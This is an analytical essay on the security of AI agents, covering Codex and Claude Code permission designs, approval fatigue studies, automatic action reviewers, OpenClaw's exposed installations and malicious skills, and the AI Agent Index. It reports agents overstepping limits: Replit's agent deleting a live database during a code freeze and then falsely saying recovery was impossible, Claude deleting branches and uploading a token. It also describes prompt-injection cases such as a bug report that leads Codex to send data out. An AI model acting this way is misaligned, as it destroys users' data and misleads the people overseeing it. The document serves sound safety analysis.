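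Anthropic also said it needed real users to discover attacks that laboratory tests would miss. Its library of attacks includes some from monitoring real use, along with others from red-teamers and automated attackers, but the company has not said how many came from each. Much of the progress may have been possible without giving so many people access, because Anthropic trained Claude to resist injections in simulated web content and OpenAI's automated attacker found the resignation attack internally.

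The argument about missing APIs is sound, but it justifies less access than the companies gave. It applies mostly to private systems, where strangers can't easily plant text. Gmail, by contrast, has an API and is one of the places where attacks are most likely. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers restrict Claude to approved sites. An agent restricted this way could do most of the work on dashboards and old systems with much less exposure to hostile pages, though it would be of little use to someone who wanted help with their inbox.

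## Coding agents (2025 and 2026): who approves each command

A coding agent writes software, runs it and tries to fix whatever breaks. This requires access to a computer's files and commands, which gives the agent more control over the computer than a browser agent has by clicking on web pages. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls studied in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), far more than any other field.

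At first, OpenAI's Codex had no internet access while it worked, and Anthropic's Claude Code asked a person for approval before each change or command. Codex still works offline by default, but users can turn on internet access. In Claude Code, a second model now gives most approvals.

### What a coding agent can reach

Suppose the programmer who looks after the website for Lucia's asks an agent why it offers tables on days when the restaurant is closed. The agent might use:

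- Files. It reads and edits the website's code. Without a sandbox, it can also open anything else on the computer that the programmer can open.
- The command line. Typed commands start programs, run tests and delete folders. The agent can also write a new program and run it, so a short list of permitted commands offers little protection if one of them runs programs.
- Credentials. Programmers' computers often hold passwords and access tokens, which let one program log in to another. A token might open the restaurant's live bookings.
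- Package registries. These are public collections of ready-made code, such as npm and PyPI. Most software depends on them, but strangers can publish there, and installing a package can run a stranger's code.
- The network. A command can download a manual, change a remote database or send the programmer's files to someone else.

An agent can do damage with this access even if nobody attacks it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mishaps from inside the company. Claude deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic blamed overeagerness, meaning Claude took initiative its user had not intended. Personal agents such as OpenClaw have much the same access.

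### Codex starts offline

OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025 as a service that ran on OpenAI's computers. Each task got a container, a temporary and isolated computing environment. The container went online to copy the user's code and install packages, and OpenAI cut the connection before the model started work. When the model finished, the user could read a log of its commands and a list of its changes before accepting the changes.

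OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) gives reasons for cutting off Codex's network access. With access, Codex could accidentally flood a website with requests or destroy data in a remote database. On a user's own computer, it could delete local files. A prompt injection could make it send the user's code to an attacker. The model ignored 98% of injections in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI relied on the sandbox to limit the damage from the rest.

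Eighteen days later, OpenAI added an option to give Codex internet access. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quotes Sam Altman's announcement, which said there were "complex tradeoffs" and told people to read about the risks. OpenAI also opened Codex to subscribers on the $20 plan that day.

The option let users allow only certain sites, or only GET and two other read-only methods. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates the danger with a bug report containing an instruction to run a command. A user tells Codex to fix the bug, and Codex runs the command, which sends the description of the user's latest change to the attacker's server. OpenAI's ready-made list of allowed sites includes GitHub, where strangers can write such reports, so an agent limited to the list could still read one.

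When the switch for internet access disappeared from some accounts in late June, one user complained in the forum thread *Codex missing internet access controls* that it was a "killer feature" and the only reason to choose Codex. OpenAI's later documentation includes the switch, which is still off by default.

OpenAI also offers a version of Codex that runs on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can edit files and run commands inside the project's folder without asking, but must ask before it changes anything elsewhere or uses the network. Its web search reads a cached index unless the user chooses live results. A setting nicknamed "yolo", which OpenAI labels "not recommended", removes the sandbox and the approvals and makes web search live.

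OpenAI (2026) described requiring its own staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox, with cached search only and approval for unfamiliar sites. Customers can therefore give Codex more freedom than OpenAI's employees can. The requirement is good evidence that the company considers the risk real, and its later incidents with internal agents suggest it was right.

### Claude Code asks first

Claude Code usually runs on the programmer's own computer. Anthropic let it read files without asking, but by default it had to ask before each file edit or command. At Lucia's, the programmer might approve a change to the calendar code, then a test, then the installation of a package for handling dates. Anthropic also provided an optional sandbox and a setting, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that skipped every permission prompt.

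In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview for business teams. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the old default, users couldn't start a large task and walk away. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen a different setting. Large organisations still had to opt in. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps too.

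| Product | What it can do without asking the user | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud, May 2025 | Anything inside its container | None while the agent works |
| Codex in the cloud, 2026 | Anything inside its container | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex on the user's computer, 2026 | Edit and run commands in the project folder | Off, and Codex asks before using it |
| Claude Code before August 2026 | Read files | The user approves each command |
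| Claude Code since August 2026 | Anything the classifier lets through | The classifier checks each command |

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was testing an agent with weaker protections than either of these. It was made by Replit, a company that lets people build and run apps online. Lemkin was "vibe coding", which meant describing what he wanted in ordinary language and letting the agent write the software. By the eighth day he was complaining about unwanted changes and invented data, but he still seemed positive about the product, according to Tom's Hardware.

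On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. He had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes, and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive commands anyway, after a database query returned no results.

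When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model can generate such an explanation whether or not it describes what happened inside the model, so the explanation is poor evidence of the cause. The agent also wrote that he could not restore the data. This was false, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described how to return an app and its database to an earlier state. Lemkin recovered the data himself. He told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

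The agent's access was the more basic problem. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent could write to it directly. Lemkin's code freeze was only text in the conversation, and Replit's software did not enforce it, so it depended on the model complying. Two months earlier, OpenAI had named accidental damage to a remote database as a reason to keep Codex offline.

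Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". Within days he announced several changes:

- Replit would automatically give each app separate databases for development and live use, with the agent limited to the development one by default.
- It would make restoring an earlier version easier.
- It would give the agent access to Replit's documentation, so that it could tell users about recovery correctly.
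- It would add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

Separating the databases was the best of these changes because it protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode still doesn't enforce a code freeze. In September, two months after the deletion, Replit also let users give the agent more autonomy, through a setting that ranges from "Low" to "Max" (*September 19, 2025*, 2025).

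Most of the details come from Lemkin and his company, though Masad confirmed the deletion. An approval prompt might have prevented the deletion, but only if Lemkin had read the command and understood that it would erase live data, and vibe coding attracts people who can't easily do that.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's February 2026 study gives unusually detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code, based on usage records from interactive sessions. To see how habits change with experience, Anthropic compared people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by the number of sessions they had completed.

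People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Claude worked without stopping for a median of about 45 seconds per turn, which leaves little time for anyone to go away. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures don't show whether anybody was watching.

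Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, and such programs can do almost anything.

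OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions one person who had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

### What 97 approvals out of 100 can tell us

At Anthropic's rate, a user who receives 100 requests approves 97 and stops three. Suppose that three of the 100 are dangerous. A careful user reads every request and stops exactly those three. An inattentive user refuses three at random, perhaps after hitting the wrong key. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the chance that the inattentive user misses all three dangerous requests is:

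97/100 × 96/99 × 95/98 ≈ 0.91

The same approval rate can therefore describe a reviewer who catches every dangerous command or one who misses them nine times out of ten. A higher rate is not necessarily worse, because if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

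To tell these users apart, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and approving the command did no harm.

Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they receive more requests.

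The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But even if careful users rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

### Automatic review

OpenAI and Anthropic responded by having a separate model check the agent's actions, as in Claude in Chrome. The checking model compares each action with the user's request and also checks for serious harm, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task.

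OpenAI's version keeps the sandbox and reviews only the actions that would leave it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the old system. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of the refused cases, which left three for a person to handle.

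Anthropic's classifier checks more actions, since Claude Code doesn't run in a sandbox by default. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, which the classifier blocked. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier blocked 937 of the testers' 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that they had approved, they stopped six that it allowed, and 110 got past both. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task.

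Anthropic also hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. In 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review. But attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without any checks, so auto mode could lower the rate very little. OpenAI's reviewer made a bigger difference, lowering the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

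Neither company claims that automatic review is reliable enough to replace all other safeguards. Anthropic's early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and the company called it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic still recommends that people check important changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its automatic reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

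### Trust or fatigue?

In February 2026 Anthropic interpreted its figures as a sign that users were learning when to trust Claude. On this view, beginners approve each step because they don't yet know what the agent does well, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. That would explain why experienced users approve automatically and also interrupt more often. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

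This argument has some merit, since a manager who checks every line of an experienced employee's work is wasting time. Users do pay attention to some decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and it comes when the user has to think about the task anyway.

But the reasons people gave Claude for interrupting it mostly concerned the quality of its work and had little to do with danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting Claude also cannot undo a command that has already run, such as one that deleted a database.

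Another explanation is that people found the prompts annoying and stopped reading them or turned them off. Developers had relied on users to review what the agents did. OpenAI's original plan for Codex listed user review among the safeguards against three of its four main risks, and Claude Code by default made a person responsible for every command. By August, Anthropic itself argued that many users approved prompts by reflex.

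Each account is probably true of a different kind of trust. A programmer who uses Claude every day quickly learns whether it writes good code, but learns much less about rare disasters, because hundreds of safe sessions look the same whether the chance of losing a database is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. People who lost a database may also have stopped using the product, so they would be missing from the group with 750 sessions.

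Convenience also had commercial value. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and longer tasks use more of the computing that Anthropic sells. The safety case for changing the default is still fairly good for the average user, who was poor at catching harmful commands.

Asking people for approval less often would not be enough to make them good reviewers. Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before they had had much time to tire.

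## Auto-GPT and OpenClaw: agents that users set up themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic could limit Codex and Claude Code because they built both the products and the models behind them. Individual programmers wrote Auto-GPT (2023) and OpenClaw (2025), which connected other companies' models to the web and to the user's files. Both programmers gave their software away, so users decided what the model could access.

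Any model that a developer sells through an API can end up in such an agent, since the customer writes the application and chooses the tools. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives up more control, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer knowing. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for Ollama, a program for running models on your own computer, and found it at 152,137 addresses. This is only a rough guide to how common the practice is, because it leaves out private copies and may count some machines twice when their addresses change.

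### Auto-GPT: GPT-4 in a loop

Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user gave the agent a name, a role and a few goals in plain English. The program then repeated these steps:

1. It sent GPT-4 the goals, a list of commands and notes on what had happened so far.
2. GPT-4 wrote a plan, criticised it and chose one command, such as searching the web or saving a file.
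3. The user approved the command.
4. The program carried it out, stored the result and started again.

GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so Auto-GPT kept older results in a separate memory and retrieved the ones that looked relevant.

Continuous mode skipped the third step. The instructions advised against using it, warning that the agent might run forever or do things its user would not have authorised. Users could still turn it on by adding one word to the command that started the program.

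Auto-GPT received around 100,000 stars in about a month on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is a kind of public bookmark. Starring a project takes little effort, so the count measures curiosity more than use. Many people who tried the agent were disappointed because it often repeated the same searches or lost track of its goal, while they paid OpenAI for every step.

Within weeks, somebody had set up ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT with goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but nothing came of it. ChaosGPT was a stunt, and GPT-4 was far from capable of achieving the goals it was given. But it showed that nobody could rely on every user to give agents sensible goals.

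### OpenClaw: an assistant in a messaging app

OpenClaw is the more serious case, because by the time it appeared models could finish many of the tasks that Auto-GPT had failed at. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. He was calling it Clawdbot by January, renamed it Moltbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. In a post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that his goal had been "to have fun and inspire people".

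OpenClaw's central program, called the gateway, runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server. It connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram to a model the user chooses, such as Claude, one of OpenAI's models or a model running on the same machine. A user could text a request to book a restaurant table for Thursday, and the model could check the calendar, fill in the restaurant's form and email the guests. If Thursday was full, the user could have it look for cancellations every hour, since OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs long after the conversation has ended. OpenClaw also keeps notes on its user's preferences and past tasks.

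An agent like this can have all six levels of access at once. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, explains that without the optional sandbox, the agent can open any file its user can, including those where OpenClaw stores passwords and access tokens.

OpenClaw spread even faster than Auto-GPT. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* counted over 85,000 GitHub stars, "all in about a week", and by 2 March there were 247,000. There are also signs of real use. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish writer's account of a year with the software, reports that the Apple Mac mini models with the most memory sold out and that people in Shenzhen queued in March to have OpenClaw installed.

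### What the documentation said

In a security guide that was online by 21 February 2026, OpenClaw's developers called it "both a product and an experiment" and wrote that there is no "perfectly secure" way to set it up. They were just as frank about prompt injection, which they said nobody had solved. OpenClaw's documentation from early May also gives the defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
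| Commands on the user's computer | Run without approval |
| Sandbox | Off |
| Control panel | Accepts connections only from the same computer, and requires a login |
| Private messages from strangers | Ignored until the user approves the sender |

These defaults keep strangers out but put few limits on the agent. The developers describe the lack of approval prompts as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". They reason that most failures happen because someone messaged the agent and it did what they asked, so the first step is to control who can message it.

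The same guide acknowledges that this does not help when the instructions are in a web page or an email that the agent reads for its owner. It suggests having a second agent with no dangerous tools read untrusted text and pass on a summary. It also tells users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later, which is good advice, but the defaults start with broad access. Following the guide takes a fair amount of knowledge about computer security, and OpenClaw attracted many people who didn't have it. One of its maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line.

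### Counting the exposed installations

MITRE (2026), a non-profit that does research for the US government, investigated several early incidents. On 25 January a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read the credentials for connected apps, and gained full control of the agent's container by typing into the chat window.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* later reported a much larger count of 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January. Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for web pages with the control panel's title under either of OpenClaw's two earlier names. A match shows that a panel was visible, but not that a stranger could use it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* added that most of the installations still required a login token.

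By late March, counts of exposed installations differed by a factor of eight. In a VentureBeat article reposted by Claw Times, a researcher from the security company Cato Networks looked up the number during an interview and found almost 500,000, up from 230,000 a week earlier. longform.social gives 63,070 for 31 March, based on a Censys method that identifies the software by how it responds. The lower number seems more trustworthy because it comes from a check of each installation rather than one live search, but *ASTELD* (2026) and others have repeated the higher one. longform.social also reports that exposure had fallen by 53% since February, but the February figure of 135,000 came from a different company, SecurityScorecard, so much of the fall may be due to a change of method.

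OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, so these users had opened it to outside connections themselves, some deliberately and others by misconfiguring a container or a rented server.

In one attack, a malicious link stole the login token of a user who clicked it, giving the attacker control of the agent even if its panel was not on the internet. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw on 29 January, but Techzine reported that most of the installations in SecurityScorecard's scan were running older versions. When OpenAI had a problem with ChatGPT's browsing in 2023, it turned the feature off for everyone, but nobody can do that with OpenClaw because each user has to install the update.

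OpenCVE, a service that tracks software flaws, had counted over 400 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April, more than ten of them critical, according to IMDA. The count is high partly because researchers examined OpenClaw far more closely than they would an obscure program with the same flaws.

### Malicious add-ons and other mishaps

The clearest evidence of real attacks concerns skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes code that teach the agent a new task. Anyone could upload one to ClawHub, the project's public registry. On 1 February, the company Koi Security scanned ClawHub and found that 341 of 2,857 skills, or about 12%, were malicious. The number had reached 824 by 16 February. Some were disguised as YouTube downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed a program that steals data from Macs.

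A skill runs with the same privileges as the agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that OpenClaw wrote downloaded skills to the user's disk without checking a signature. Sometimes an agent, rather than a person, chose the skill. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub let agents search for new skills and add them on their own.

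A skill's popularity did not show that it was safe either. MITRE describes researchers who exploited flaws in the registry to make a poisoned test skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Because the researchers had manipulated the registry, that figure is weak evidence of how many people installed the skill.

Carelessly written skills are a separate problem. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit in which about 26% of community-made tools had security vulnerabilities. Most of these tools' developers presumably meant no harm, but a skill that mishandles a password can still leak it.

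Other harm is harder to measure. MITRE lists techniques attackers could use against OpenClaw and rates most as "demonstrated", meaning researchers have shown they work. It rates attacks through third-party skills and data theft through the agent's tools as "realized", its term for techniques seen in real attacks. Evidence of attackers searching for exposed agents was weaker. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reported that volunteer-run sensors had recorded probes for OpenClaw since 10 March, but apparently all from a single address.

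Some mishaps involved no attacker. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a February Business Insider report that OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Meta's director of AI alignment, whose job is to make AI do what people intend. Another user, a computer science student, told his agent to explore sites for AI agents and later found that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. Neither mishap was a disaster, but both people knew more about the technology than most of its future users will.

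### Warnings, restrictions and a job offer

Governments mostly responded with advice. Belgium's cybersecurity centre warned about the critical flaws, and *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes joint guidance from agencies in several countries, including Australia, that treated autonomous agents as a critical route for attacks. IMDA recommended running OpenClaw on a separate device with its own accounts and keeping it away from financial transactions. It also advised enforcing approvals in software instead of relying on written instructions, as Lemkin had done when he lost his database at Replit. China went further in March and restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while some of its local governments were trying to build an industry around it.

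Users ran OpenClaw on ordinary Claude subscriptions until Anthropic barred this, according to Xataka. They could still buy access through the API, where heavy use costs more. The restriction may have had more to do with the cost of serving agents that run all day than with safety.

Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026) that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. OpenAI was already sponsoring the project, according to a post by Steinberger quoted in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*. He said he next wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and that this would take a lot more thought about safety. OpenAI was supporting a program that ran commands without asking for approval in the same year it required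 its own staff to keep Codex in a sandbox.

Rival products followed quickly. Xataka lists agents from Google, Perplexity, Meta and Nvidia, two from Xiaomi and LG that are built on OpenClaw, and OpenAI's "dots", which work around the clock on the company's servers. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hails OpenClaw as helping the future of robotics* reports that Huang presented a container for such agents at a London event and argued for giving them only the privileges their task requires.

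Anthropic's version, Claude Duet, appeared in October 2026 as a preview for US subscribers on a waitlist. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* describes an agent with access to more than 6,000 connectors that checks the user's accounts every few hours. Duet's access is similar to OpenClaw's, but it must get approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file. It will not trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user agrees.

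OpenClaw has become somewhat safer. In a May blog post, its developers described scanning ClawHub's plugins (add-ons that run inside the gateway) and blocking those marked as malicious. They were also working on fewer and better approval prompts, because users who got too many would "flip on YOLO mode". They said they would not promise risk-free agents or pretend that "users do not own their own machines". Version 2.0, released on 30 August, is easier to install, but the sandbox is still off by default.

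### Does a developer's caution matter if users connect the model anyway?

If Anthropic decided that Claude should never read anyone's email, a user could still install OpenClaw, buy access to Claude through the API and have it reading their inbox that afternoon, with fewer safeguards than Anthropic would have provided. On this argument, a cautious developer loses customers without protecting anyone. Mowshowitz had made a similar argument about ChatGPT plugins in 2023, and many OpenClaw users took it for granted. *How to Harden OpenClaw Security* told readers that "that ship has sailed" and offered ways to reduce harm for people who would run it anyway.

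Auto-GPT and OpenClaw show that some users will do this within weeks, though how many is less clear. Steinberger's remark about his mother implies that OpenClaw was not yet for people like her. A company that puts the same access in a phone app will reach many people who would never have opened a command line.

Developers also keep some control over agents they did not build. They set the price of using their models, which adds up quickly because an agent calls the model again at every step. They can also change the terms, as Anthropic did with subscriptions, although a user can respond by switching to another company's model. A user who switches to a cheaper model to save money may end up less protected, because the agent can keep the same access and OpenClaw's documentation warns that older and smaller models are much easier to trick.

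Developers can also reuse defaults from other products. OpenClaw now offers users of OpenAI's models the automatic reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. Open-source software can also have stricter defaults, and Steinberger could have chosen them for OpenClaw. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes two variants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, that do not connect to ClawHub unless the user installs it. ZeroClaw also restricts which commands can use the network.

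The developer's best tool is probably the model's behaviour, because it comes with the model wherever a user runs it. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* advised people who insisted on running OpenClaw to use Claude Opus 4.5, which it considered the best at spotting prompt injections. In Anthropic's later browser tests, Opus 5 resisted far more attacks than Opus 4.5, even without outside safeguards. If the improvement carries over to other software, everyone who upgraded their agent's model benefited somewhat without changing any other settings.

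An agent still needs a sandbox even if it runs on a better model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks succeeded against QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, including 80% of the attempts to send data out. That overall rate of 55% is far too high for an agent with someone's passwords, though it doesn't measure an ordinary user's risk, because the researchers chose the attacks.

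Another problem with developers' argument that this kind of access is inevitable is that their own decisions helped bring it about. Auto-GPT and OpenClaw both put a model in a loop with tools and memory, and both let users skip approvals. OpenClaw succeeded where Auto-GPT had failed mainly because the models had become much better and their developers had chosen to sell them to anyone who wanted to write such a program. OpenAI then hired the person who wrote the most popular one.

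The argument is much stronger for published weights. A developer cannot raise the price of a model that people have already downloaded, or cut off a user who connects it to something dangerous. The developer can train the model to resist attacks before publishing it, but users can retrain it, and those who keep an old version will never get later improvements.

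## The AI Agent Index: what developers disclose about thirty agent products

The agents in the previous sections are a poor sample of the market. Replit's agent became famous because it deleted a database, and OpenClaw because it spread quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the market, recording the same details about 30 products. It was released in February 2026, with data up to the end of 2025, and a peer-reviewed version followed that June.

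The AI Agent Index is based on what developers have made public and did not test how the agents behaved. Its counts are therefore good evidence of what companies disclose, but weaker evidence of how safely they build.

### Choosing thirty products

The researchers found 95 candidates with the help of language models. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, to be included a product had to work with little human oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be general-purpose, usable by the public off the shelf, and show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

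The index included only products with write access, so it can't show what share of AI products have it. It is more useful for finding out which controls companies describe for products that can act.

The AI Agent Index sorts the products into 12 chat agents, five browser agents and 13 enterprise agents, which businesses set up to handle routine work. Some products could fit more than one category. ChatGPT agent operates a browser but counts as a chat agent, and a product called Browser Use counts as an enterprise agent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together make ten of the 30 products, so one company's practices can affect several entries.

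Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, in six categories:

- the product, including its price and release date
- the company and its policies
- technical capabilities
- autonomy and user control
- dealings with websites, other software and other people
- safety and evaluation

A second person checked every entry. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. In December 2025 they sent drafts to the companies and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

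These are the main counts:

| Finding | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Published, stable details that let websites identify the agent | 7 |
| Requests that look like an ordinary Chrome user's | 6 |
| Stated policy that the company's crawlers obey robots.txt | 6 |
| No clear statement about how the agent treats websites | 16 |
| Safety document specific to the agent | 4 |
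| Published results from the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 |

### What the agents can do without a person

All five browser agents click, type and move between pages. Developers advertise seven of the 30 products for this kind of work, such as filling in forms or making bookings. Four products work from the command line, where they edit files and run commands, and eight of the enterprise products update customer records. Twenty of the 30 products support MCP, the common standard for connecting models to tools.

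The AI Agent Index rates autonomy on a five-level scale, by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 2 they work together, and at level 3 the agent takes the initiative but consults the user. At level 4 the user steps in only when the agent needs approval or gets stuck, and at level 5 the user can only watch.

Chat agents mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. An enterprise agent operates at level 1 or 2 while an employee is designing it, but can operate anywhere from level 3 to level 5 once it is running. Six of the enterprise products can start work with no person involved when something happens, such as an email arriving. An employee might decide which messages the agent should answer and then not see the replies it sends.

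Most of the products ask for approval before some actions but not others, so there is no single count of products that require it. Three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Some of this is out of date, since Claude Code now leaves most approval decisions to a classifier by default.

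A stop button is a more basic control, and ten products don't clearly document one. For four of them, including IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and HubSpot's Breeze, the AI Agent Index found no documented way to stop an agent that runs on its own. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all of its agents at once, so a company running 40 agents would have to stop all of them to keep one from emailing the wrong customers.

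Users also need to notice that something is wrong. Ten products show a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six show a summary of its reasoning. For many of the enterprise products, the researchers could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs.

### Hiding from websites

Browsers and other programs normally send websites a label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software making the request. A developer can also publish the network addresses its agent uses, so that a site can check the label. Seven of the 30 products have both an identifying label and published addresses. Six others send a label like Chrome's from the kind of address an ordinary person would have. Only ChatGPT agent signs its requests, which makes it much harder to impersonate.

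The AI Agent Index reports that agents acting for a user often ignore robots.txt, a site's request that automated visitors avoid certain pages, but it does not count how many do. The developers of six products promise to obey robots.txt, but the promise covers crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, and may not cover an agent that books a table for a user. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems designed to block bots.

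Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone is like a human assistant doing it, so rules written for crawlers should not apply. The argument is fair when the assistant is only reading a page. People don't check robots.txt before looking up a restaurant's opening hours, and it shouldn't matter much to Lucia's whether a customer or the customer's software reads them.

It is a much weaker argument for disguising the agent. A human assistant who phones Lucia's usually says who the booking is for. If agents reserved tables at five restaurants for each customer and cancelled four of them, Lucia's would want to know which bookings came from agents, and might reasonably ask for a deposit. It can't single out those bookings if the agent looks like any other visitor. Other people often can't tell either, since 21 of the products have no documented default for telling people that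 they are dealing with an AI.

OpenAI's first browsing tool for ChatGPT, released in 2023, obeyed robots.txt and could not submit forms. By 2025, developers were selling agents to the public that could submit forms, and most of these developers had not clearly stated how their agents should behave on websites.

### Testing the model but not the agent

The AI Agent Index found no public information for 227 of 1,350 fields across all 30 products. Information was missing for 56% of the safety and evaluation fields (135 of 240), compared with about 8% of the rest.

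Large AI companies usually publish a system card, or safety report, for each new model. The AI Agent Index also looked for documents of this kind that evaluate the agent built around the model, and it lists them for four products: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none of the 20 products from other companies has one. The count of four may be too high, because the evaluations listed for Claude Code are sections of the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5.

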